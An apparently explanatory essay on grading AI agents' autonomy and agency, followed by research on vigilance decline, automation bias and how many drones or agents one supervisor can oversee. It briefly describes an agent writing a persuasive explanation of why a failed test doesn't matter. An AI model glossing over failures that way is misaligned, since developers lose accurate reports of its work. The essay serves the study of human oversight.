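Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate* to show others how much autonomy a developer has chosen to give an agent. This digital document would state the highest level at which the agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent to an outside body, along with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. This would help them avoid, for example, a team of only Level 1 agents, all waiting for instructions.

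An agent's certified autonomy level would indicate less about its danger than it might appear to. Feng and colleagues themselves compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money alone with a Level 4 agent that needs one approval to do the same. The risks are similar if the user simply clicks "yes".

The proposed test has a more serious weakness. In Feng and colleagues' *assisted evaluation*, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a helper offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reaches that rate. If the required rate were 80 per cent, an agent that achieved 62 per cent alone, 70 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice would be at Level 3.

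This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends heavily on capability. With a better model, the same agent might reach 80 per cent alone and move to Level 5 without any change in the user's role. An unreliable agent that never consults anyone could get a low grade because it needs so much help, even though its users have almost no control over it. An outside body would also have to check what the agent does when nobody has offered to help.

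### Scales adapted from driving

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) bases its autonomy scale on SAE International's levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from A.0 to A.5 and grades how much an agent can do without direction from its "principal", the person or system it acts for. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the agent does most tasks independently but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it needs no oversight.

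They did not think autonomy was enough to describe an agent, so they added scales for efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. The result is a profile. They published four, all for systems that newer ones have since overtaken:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
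| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy grade, but AlphaGo can affect only a game, while Claude could operate a web browser. The efficacy scale captures this difference by combining the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment, which can be simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent affects the outside world only through people). An agent that deletes a company's live database doesn't fit any of the three types, because the database is real, the agent acts on it directly, and the deletion moves no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their grid as initial guidance, and it needs the most work for software agents.

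Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapted the driving levels differently. On this scale, an agent at Level 3 or above can decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied the scale to agents that sent email, managed files and ran commands by themselves, and placed them at Level 2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. An agent that did all this without consulting anyone would be near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. An agent that ranks low on Mirsky's scale but high on Feng and colleagues' is dangerous, because it can't reliably tell when it needs help and nobody is checking its work.

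Researchers using different scales are wary of the highest level. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) grades agents by how much control people cede to them and rejects the highest level outright. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept their highest level, A.5, only for an agent with limited capabilities, reliable alignment and fully contained effects.

### Autonomy and agency

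Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends largely on the agent's tools. The background calculator has little agency because it can only do arithmetic. An agent with access to email, files and a bank account has a great deal, even if it asks permission for everything.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turned agency into a five-level scale of its own:

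1. The agent works only with material the user supplies.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as a sandbox, an isolated space where code can't affect anything outside.
3. It reads outside sources but can't change them.
4. It makes outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Autonomy determines whether a person must approve an action, and agency includes whether anyone can reverse it. Approving a payment, for example, doesn't make the money easier to recover. Safin and Balta therefore argue that the less often people check an agent, the less designers should allow it to change. They consider it reasonable for an agent to monitor new legislation and post briefings with full autonomy, because it can only read its sources.

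Designers can lower agency by removing a tool or by restricting which requests it accepts. A restricted tool rejects forbidden requests, so the limit holds even when the model makes a mistake. Designers can also use *write staging*, in which the agent creates a draft and a separate step makes it final.

Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers required human approval only when the software had low confidence. They graded the emails at agency level 4, since staff who received the wrong document could correct the error. That seems generous, because if a misdirected letter contains a citizen's private details, the wrong person has already read them by the time it is forwarded.

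### Capability and allowed autonomy

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme used at the oil company ExxonMobil. The scheme grades capability from C1 to C5 and permission, or "allowed autonomy", from A1 to A5.

At A1, people do the work and call on agents for small tasks. At A2, agents only give advice. At A3, they act under supervision, and a person must approve each action unless it can be reversed or its damage limited. At A4, people set goals and limits but don't watch each step, and at A5 they set only policies. Reviewers first assess capability, which determines the highest level they may consider. They then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the team has to redesign the system.

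Zheng and colleagues give two examples. The first system finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. Each of its agents is at C3, but together they can plan and complete the whole job, so the system is at C4. The company allows it only A3, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The second system helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is at C3, but the company restricts it to advice at A2, partly because nobody can undo the choice of a wrong-sized part once the part is down a well.

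Zheng and colleagues say these cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. They report no error or accident rates, so the cases show only that reviewers can use the framework to reach a decision.

Their scheme also conflicts with the claim that capability and autonomy are separate. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each capability level, so a basic pattern-recognition model at C1 can run only when a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues would let a limited agent work unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They have the better argument for such jobs, because a program that can only sort photographs into folders can do so safely overnight without advanced reasoning. A capability limit makes more sense for open-ended work.

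### Grading a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's payment page. The agent is allowed to edit files, run tests and deploy the new version to customers. It edits on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main program until someone merges it. The developer hasn't listed any actions that need approval, so the agent contacts the developer only when it gets stuck. All three actions are therefore at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

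| Action | Autonomy level | Agency level | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests in a sandbox | 4 | 2 | The developer loses a few minutes |
| Edit files on a branch | 4 | 4 | The developer restores the earlier version |
| Deploy to customers | 4 | 5 | The shop charges some customers twice |

If one action in 100 goes wrong, 100 tests, 100 edits and 100 deployments would each be expected to produce one error. Correcting it would take five minutes for a test, half an hour for an edit and 20 hours for a deployment, including the refunds. Deployments would therefore need 240 times as much correction time as tests, at the same autonomy level and error rate. Reinstalling the old version of the shop takes moments, but customers would still need refunds.

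The agency level depends on the setting as well as the action. If the tests connect to the real payment service by mistake, they can charge real cards, and running them moves from level 2 to level 5.

Suppose the developer adds an approval gate for deployment, which may prevent the double charges. The agent is still at Level 4, because an approver's role includes consenting to consequential actions. Deployment is still at agency level 5, because its effects are just as hard to reverse. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, however, the gate moves deployment from level 7 to level 5 if the agent previously reported each deployment afterwards.

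Write staging would lower the agency level. The agent could deploy to a copy of the shop that customers cannot see, and a person could later make that version public. The agent's action would then be at level 4.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines autonomy with other risks in a single assessment. On autonomy alone, it rates Levels 1 and 2 of Feng and colleagues' scale as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. It also scores twelve features from 1 to 3, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of the potential harm. A single score of 3 makes the agent high risk. The payment agent would be high risk whether or not the developer approves deployment, because deployment affects the public.

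Liu and colleagues also average the scores to separate low risk from medium, but the average never affects the result. It can't reach their threshold of 1.5 unless at least one feature scores 2, and a single 2 already makes the agent medium risk.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who heads the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, argues for giving AI agents autonomy levels like those used for cars and drones. Reavis argues that levels give regulators, manufacturers and insurers a shared vocabulary and let them match controls to risk. For example, a drone flying itself over a city faces stricter requirements than one under manual control in the countryside. Similarly, under Reavis's proposal, a business owner could authorise an agent that needs approval for every action, but senior executives would have to accept the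 risk of one that people only monitor.

A shared vocabulary might also help users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. A published level could make this clear, but only if it described the agent as the user had set it up.

The comparison between drones and AI agents is weakest on testing. A manufacturer can test a drone at the limits of wind, weight and range before a regulator approves it. A general-purpose agent is harder to test because users can ask it for almost anything. Feng and colleagues propose tying each certificate to an environment, but their example environment is a computer with a web browser and a command line, which excludes few tasks.

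Agents also change too quickly for a lasting grade. EASA fixes an AI system's level for the life of the design, but developers replace an agent's model every few months. Under the certificate proposal, a new model or tool can invalidate the certificate, so four model updates a year could mean four renewals. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor updates, but a new model is rarely minor because it can change the agent's behaviour on every task.

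Users can also change an agent's level of autonomy. Drone pilots switch between modes too, but the manufacturer has defined and tested each one. A coding agent's user can go from approving every command to approving none by changing one setting, on a task the developer never tested. The level is then as much the user's decision as the developer's, so a certificate that states a maximum level would mean little unless the software prevented users from exceeding it.

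*Mind The Gap* (2026) raises a more basic objection, calling levels of autonomy a "fallacy". It argues that a single continuous scale hides the structural difference between a chatbot and an agent that acts through other software. The objection is strong against scales that measure only human involvement, but weaker against the agency scale, which clearly separates agents that can only read (level 3) from those that can make changes (level 4).

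As with aircraft, grading an agent's autonomy task by task is more useful than giving the whole agent a single grade. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an AI model, nine contributors rated how autonomously AI had worked on 11 types of task. The team's grades ranged from Level 2 for designing the model's architecture to Level 4 for running experiments. These grades are the builders' opinions of their own project, but they support the FAA's practice of grading individual tasks.

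Aviation's practice of grading autonomy for each task under stated conditions is therefore the part of its approach most worth borrowing. A company could let an agent edit one project freely, run tests only in a sandbox and deploy only with approval. Reavis insists that software must enforce such limits, because a rule confining an agent to test systems is meaningless if the agent still has access to live ones. An enforced approval requirement also keeps working when the developer replaces the model, but the supervisor's experience may become less useful because the new model can make mistakes the supervisor hasn't learned to look for.

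## What monitoring does to attention and skill

Most autonomy levels below the highest rely on a person to notice trouble and deal with it. But watching a machine that nearly always works makes people worse at both. Their attention drops within the first half-hour, they check less as their trust grows, and they gradually lose skills they no longer use.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a radar screen. The observers were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

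Mackworth devised a laboratory version of the job. As Noyes describes it, participants watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps, and they reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

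People are worse at detecting signals that are rare and hard to predict. They also do worse when there are more harmless events among the signals, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. Someone supervising one drone on a quiet route faces rare, unpredictable signals. Someone following a busy coding agent faces these too, along with many harmless commands.

Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell a signal from a non-signal, from their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a signal. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals the person reports, F is the share of non-signals they report as signals, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

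Suppose a supervisor catches 80 per cent of faults at the start of a shift and 70 per cent an hour later. There are at least three possible explanations:

| | Faults caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Later, if the supervisor has become more cautious | 70% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| Later, if the supervisor is less able to recognise faults | 70% | 5% | 2.2 |
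| Later, if the supervisor looks away an eighth of the time | 70% | 4.4% | 2.2 |

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes two studies published in 1963 that reached opposite conclusions about why people miss more signals over time. Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious about reporting signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. Only false alarms distinguish these explanations, and many experiments produce very few of them. Another serious possibility in the review is that people stop looking. The explanation matters to designers because a clearer display won't help a supervisor who isn't looking at it.

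The decline is also less uniform than the clock test suggests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and got worse from the first signal. In other experiments, people watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout.

### The ironies of automation

An alarm can do some of the watching, but attention is only part of the problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has six main steps:

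1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest. The person ends up monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, often with little support for either job.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. A practised person moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, corrects too far and can't easily tell whether the plant or their own control is at fault.
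3. Finding the fault requires knowledge of the process. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily if they rarely need it.
4. Good decisions also require an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. People who controlled plants manually would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone responding to a sudden failure has no such time.
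5. People can't keep watching effectively for rare faults, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody must then notice when the alarm fails. Making people write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without taking them in.
6. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better or faster than a person. The person therefore can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

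Bainbridge concluded that the person who takes over needs to be more skilled and under less pressure than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Automation tends to leave that person less skilled and under more pressure. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

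The second step applies less to many modern drones, which have no manual controls for a supervisor to forget how to use. But the supervisor still needs to work out why a drone is drifting and where it can safely land, so the third and fourth steps remain important. The sixth step is weakest where checking is much easier than doing the work. A developer can sometimes run a test that shows in seconds whether a program gives the right answer, even if it would have taken days to write.

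The FAA also warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not get enough practice to do the same tasks when it is unavailable. It has encouraged pilots to maintain their manual flying skills, and it asks designers to consider the loss of mental skills as well as physical ones.

### Complacency and automation bias

People also check a machine less once they have seen it work well. *Complacency* means failing to check the automation closely enough. *Automation bias* means giving its output too much weight, by following wrong advice or by failing to act because it raised no alert. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) treats the two as overlapping problems in which attention plays a central part.

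Suppose a delivery drone's software reports that a garden is clear when a child is standing near a hedge. A supervisor who approves the delivery without looking at the image is complacent. A supervisor who looks, sees a shape by the hedge and accepts the software's report anyway shows automation bias. Requiring the supervisor to open the image might help with complacency, but it would do little about automation bias.

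Checking less can seem reasonable to the reviewer. If a coding agent makes one serious mistake in every 500 changes and each check takes two minutes, a developer who checks every change spends about 17 hours per serious mistake found. Skipping the checks saves time until a mistake takes far more than 17 hours to fix. A company that lists human review as a safeguard relies on the developer to keep checking anyway.

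Automation doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled experiments on aids that diagnose problems. They found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent.

When faults are rare, however, an alarm's overall reliability is a poor guide to its usefulness. If 10 of 1,000 flights develop a fault, an alarm that catches nine of them but also sounds on 5 per cent of the healthy flights will produce about 50 false alarms. It is right on about 95 per cent of flights, yet only about one alarm in seven is real. An alarm that never sounded would be right on 99 per cent of flights but would miss every fault.

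### Losing track of the situation

Someone who stops checking also loses situation awareness. In an experiment, researchers gave people an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, to help with a navigation task, and the system then failed. People with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

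Leaving the operator one important decision may help them stay attentive. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a simulated combat task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. They tracked less accurately under manual control than under either automated condition.

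### Better routine work, worse recovery

If automation improves normal performance but leaves people less able to take over when it fails, a higher degree of automation should help more while it works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation ("DOA" in the title) increases when a machine does more of a task or takes over its later stages, such as choosing an action.

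They had tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 studies. Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to +1. A study with three degrees of automation, for example, allows three pairwise comparisons. Tau is +1 if performance is better with the higher degree in all three, and (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33, if it is better in one and worse in two.

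| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the predicted trade-off, but the results varied a good deal between studies. Of the 11 studies that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Tau also shows only the direction of an effect, so a slightly slower response and a crash could count equally.

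The trade-off was sharper in six studies that compared automation for analysing information with automation that also helped to choose or carry out actions. The averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This suggests that people cope better with a failure if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But judging by the individual results, only two of the six studies can have contributed to the recovery average, so it needs much more support.

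### The evidence from experienced workers

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students doing simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope power plant simulator, where they carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

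Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails. The "failure" in the experiment was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the automation, a computerised system that helped the crews follow procedures, kept working. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve.

They also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that, with eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. They added that it tested situation awareness by asking crews which plant measurements were important, which an experienced crew might know without having noticed the current values. The crews' own ratings of how far automation left them out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

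The reply is convincing about this experiment, but it doesn't make student studies a reliable guide to professional work. In a separate response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one may not predict performance in the other. Their 2018 presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment", lists simulator studies going back to 1997.

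The dispute is useful for drone designers because it separates two kinds of failure. More automation may help the supervisor respond when a motor weakens while the autopilot is working, but when the autopilot itself makes the mistake, the supervisor has to recognise it without that help. Testing only the first kind of failure can make a highly automated drone look safer than it is.

Field evidence from drones is still limited. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) compared 16 flights within the pilot's visual line of sight with three flights beyond it that were more highly automated, all in upstate New York. Qualified observers rated how well the pilots monitored the flights. On the flights beyond visual line of sight, the average rating for following the drone's track was about 5 per cent lower, but situation awareness was rated slightly higher, receiving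 the top rating every time.

The same two pilots flew all 19 flights. Estimated statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) ranged from 19 to 61 per cent for the measures of pilot performance. No flight lasted more than 23 minutes, so the pilots had less time to lose attention than Mackworth's participants in a two-hour session. They also flew in good weather, with observers present, so the results can't show how a lone supervisor would perform late in a long, uneventful shift. Earlier research cited in the study linked long surveillance missions to fatigue and loss of engagement, and linked being out of the loop to boredom.

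Research on cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found drivers glanced away from the road markedly more under partial automation, while others did not.

### What carries over to AI agents

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. The analogy is reasonable, but some steps of the argument carry over better than others.

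The vigilance experiments are the least direct match for overseeing AI agents. A radar observer waits for a signal that may disappear, whereas a developer can read an agent's changes after it has finished, at any speed and more than once. Developers in Park and colleagues' study let their attention wander while agents worked, sometimes to YouTube, but the study did not measure whether they missed more errors as a result. Wandering attention matters more when an agent's actions take effect before a final review, such as sending emails or changing a live system.

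The loss of an up-to-date picture carries over more directly to AI agents. Developers who write a program themselves learn why each part is there as they go. If an agent writes it, they have to work this out afterwards from the code and the agent's explanations. They can usually pause the agent to do so, but this takes time, and developers often use agents to save time.

Bainbridge's concern about later generations also seems to apply to coding agents. Many people who now supervise these agents learned to find faults by writing and repairing code. Someone who starts out by supervising agents may get much less of that practice. The older research on plants and aircraft can't settle whether reviewing an agent's work can teach the same skill, so experiments are needed.

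Automation bias may be a greater risk with agents than with conventional autopilots, whose results are easier to check. An agent can write a fluent explanation of why a failed test doesn't matter, and the developer may accept it without investigating. The explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake, so it is weak evidence that the work is correct.

### What helps

The simplest remedies for falling attention have some of the best evidence. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on how well people were doing, or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in *The vigilance decrement*, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Noyes reports that Mackworth also got a short-term improvement from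 amphetamines.

Designers can also make signals easier to notice. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect stronger and longer-lasting signals more reliably, though extending a signal beyond about four seconds helps little. Presenting a signal as both a sound and an image works better than using either alone. Practising with frequent signals also helps people detect more of them, even when signals later become rare. In one experiment, people who had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, showed no decline.

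Alarms are essential for rare faults, but Bainbridge warned that too many flashing lights would confuse people. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. An autopilot might make up for a weakening motor, for example, until it has no power left to do so. A drone should therefore report when it is working unusually hard, as well as raise an alarm when it leaves its route. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a person may not notice a gradual decline.

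Returning the task to the person from time to time can prevent complacency. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, this effect is well established in experiments, and the paper's computer model of human performance reproduces it. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in each shift. A software team could have developers fix some faults without an agent, although this would be an untested extension of the finding.

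Planting artificial faults gives people more to find, but Bainbridge warned that deliberately making the computer fail more often would destroy trust in it. Planting them in a simulator instead avoids this problem.

Another proposal is to make automation more transparent, so that people can see what it is doing and why. A NASA presentation argues that this could improve the response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation. That is plausible, but the 18-study meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the trade-off, although it had too little data to rule out an effect.

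Bainbridge recommended simulators where manual practice on the real system is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. Training becomes more important as automation improves, because a supervisor who rarely intervenes gets little practice on the job.

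## One supervisor for many aircraft or agents

Companies would like each person to supervise many machines because staff are expensive and pilots are scarce, even though attention and skill can fail when a person supervises just one. Researchers call the number of machines that one person can supervise effectively at once *fan-out*. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reviewed simulations in which fan-out ranged from 1 to 12 for aircraft and from 1 to 8 for ground vehicles, at various levels of autonomy.

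### Neglect time and interaction time

The basic formula for fan-out comes from research on ground robots and uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor takes to bring its performance back to an acceptable level.

While one drone flies unattended for its neglect time, the supervisor can help NT ÷ IT others. Counting the first drone as well gives:

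fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. Fan-out is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7. Each drone needs help once every 140 seconds, and helping seven drones takes exactly 140 seconds, so the supervisor is always busy. The arrangement works only if no two drones need help at once.

Earlier studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that supervisors' performance fell significantly when their utilisation, the share of time they spend actively working, passed 70 per cent. Each drone in the example takes up 20 ÷ 140, or about 14 per cent, of the supervisor's time. Four drones take up 57 per cent and five take up 71 per cent, so the practical limit is four or five.

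Several drones can also need help at once. The table below compares evenly spaced requests with random ones. The random case uses a standard queueing model in which neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed with the same averages of 120 and 20 seconds.

| Drones | Supervisor busy, even spacing | Supervisor busy, random timing | Average wait for help, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|
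| 4 | 57% | 53% | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 71% | 64% | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 86% | 74% | 23 seconds |
| 7 | 100% | 81% | 32 seconds |

With seven drones and random timing, the supervisor is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help waits 32 seconds on average. A company that looked only at idle time might overestimate how many drones the supervisor can handle.

### Three kinds of waiting

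Cummings and Mitchell argued that predictions of fan-out should include the time that machines spend waiting. They identified three causes:

- Interaction: the drone waits while the supervisor works out what is wrong, chooses a solution and sends it.
- Queueing: the drone waits because the supervisor is helping another one.
- Lost situation awareness: the drone waits because the supervisor hasn't noticed that it needs help.

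Interaction time already includes the first of these. They added the other two together as waiting time (WT) and changed the formula to:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each intervention in the earlier example also involves 20 seconds of waiting, fan-out falls from 7 to 4, because 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4.

The new formula treats waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. This is reasonable when the supervisor has failed to notice a problem, because that time is lost. It is less reasonable for queueing, because the supervisor spends that time helping another drone, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. The result is best read as a cautious estimate. Cummings and Mitchell described it as an upper limit rather than a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person could control.

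They tested the idea with 12 people, nine of whom had piloting experience, though none had operated drones professionally. Each person supervised four simulated military drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their routes automatically, and the supervisor changed plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

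Each participant used one of four versions of the software, with three people on each version. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a timeline. The third also highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to relieve them. The fourth armed and fired weapons automatically unless the supervisor objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

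Lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting, 63 per cent in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some supervisors forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, while others let a drone fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it.

In the harder session, users of the third version unexpectedly became preoccupied with the software's suggestions for improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Each suggestion solved one conflict but could create another. These users had statistically significantly longer queues than people with the automatic version. Their queues were also longer than those of people with the plain timeline, but that difference was not significant.

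Including waiting time reduced estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent in the harder session, depending on the software version. The 36 per cent reduction was for the automatic version, so even supervisors who only had to veto actions missed problems elsewhere. These capacities are calculated, since every participant supervised exactly four drones. The ranking of the four versions is also uncertain, because only three people used each one.

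The experiment could not separate the time supervisors needed to reorient themselves after switching drones from the time they needed to find a solution. Mouse clicks showed when a supervisor selected a drone, but not when they had understood its situation. The distinction matters for design because a display that summarises what a drone has been doing might shorten reorientation without helping supervisors find a solution faster.

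### Where the formula breaks

Fan-out relies on averages, which are a poor guide to emergencies. Suppose a gust pushes all seven drones in the first example off course at once, and the supervisor must start helping each one within 60 seconds. If each drone takes 20 seconds, the supervisor reaches the fourth just in time, but the last three wait 80, 100 and 120 seconds.

Such coincidences would be rare if drones failed independently. If each of seven drones has a 1 per cent chance of an emergency in a given hour, the chance that two or more have one in the same hour is about 0.2 per cent. But if the emergencies are caused by a storm that affects every drone, there is a 1 per cent chance that all seven need help in the same hour. Each drone is as safe as before, but the supervisor's job is much harder. A faulty software update or the failure of a shared radio network could have the same effect.

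Each drone needs a safe automatic response, such as landing or returning home, that it can carry out while it waits for the supervisor. Leaving the supervisor some spare time is not enough on its own, because even with four drones instead of seven, the last would still wait 60 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell note that most vehicles can follow such a contingency plan, but that missions suffer if waits grow unexpectedly.

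The formula also assumes that the machines are alike and work independently. For a mixed fleet, it is easier to add up the share of the supervisor's time that each machine needs, IT ÷ (NT + IT). The four drones in the example need 57 per cent. If the company adds an inspection drone that can fly alone for only 60 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help, that drone needs 40 per cent, nearly as much as three of the others. The total is then 97 per cent.

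Even this sum leaves out the effort of switching between different kinds of work. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, a NASA-led paper by Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, describes one pilot in Texas with four uncrewed aircraft. One has just taken off from Fort Worth, another is approaching the Dallas area, the third is taxiing at Waco, and the fourth is joining the traffic around a small airport without a control tower.

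The four aircraft may use four different types of command link. Three are under air traffic control, so the pilot must talk to a different controller for each, and must also listen to the shared radio frequency near the fourth. Two controllers may call at the same time. Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest that digital messages could partly solve this, because a pilot can read messages one after another but can't hold two spoken conversations at once.

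### ASSURE's models of 100 delivery drones

The FAA funded a study of these limits by ASSURE, an alliance of research universities. The project, A26, produced *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022). Its team first reviewed about 100 papers and found no field studies in which people supervised several aircraft on realistic missions. Most experiments used simulations without realistic aircraft control, and the groups ranged from two to 20 vehicles. The team found too little data on groups of more than 10 to 15 drones to build a workload model.

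It therefore studied two imaginary operations. In the first, one person supervises up to 100 identical delivery drones. ASSURE calls this "loosely coupled" because each drone can finish its delivery without coordinating with the others. In the second, "tightly coupled" operation, one person supervises up to 11 drones of different types during a controlled burn along a ridge. Some drones light the fire while others watch it, so they have to coordinate.

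The firefighting operation has about a ninth as many drones as the delivery operation, but its supervisor must perform nearly twice as many different tasks. It also offers many more opportunities for errors of skill, mainly in communicating with other people and directing several types of drone. The team did not estimate how likely or serious each error would be. Even so, the comparison shows why a drone-to-supervisor ratio approved for deliveries would be a poor guide to firefighting.

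The team also listed 78 possible causes of bad decisions. Eighteen concerned the supervisor's interaction with automation. Four of these were hardware or software failures, and the other 14 were human biases, such as trusting the automation too much or misunderstanding it. The team suggested training or clearer displays to address the biases.

The researchers then simulated the supervisors themselves with IMPRINT Pro, a US Army Research Laboratory program that estimates a person's workload from a list of tasks and the time each takes. The program normally adds the same workload for every extra drone. The researchers thought this was unrealistic, so they made workload depend on the time needed to search a display, which they assumed would grow logarithmically with the number of drones. With a simple logarithm, going from 10 drones to 100 doubles the workload instead of multiplying it by ten.

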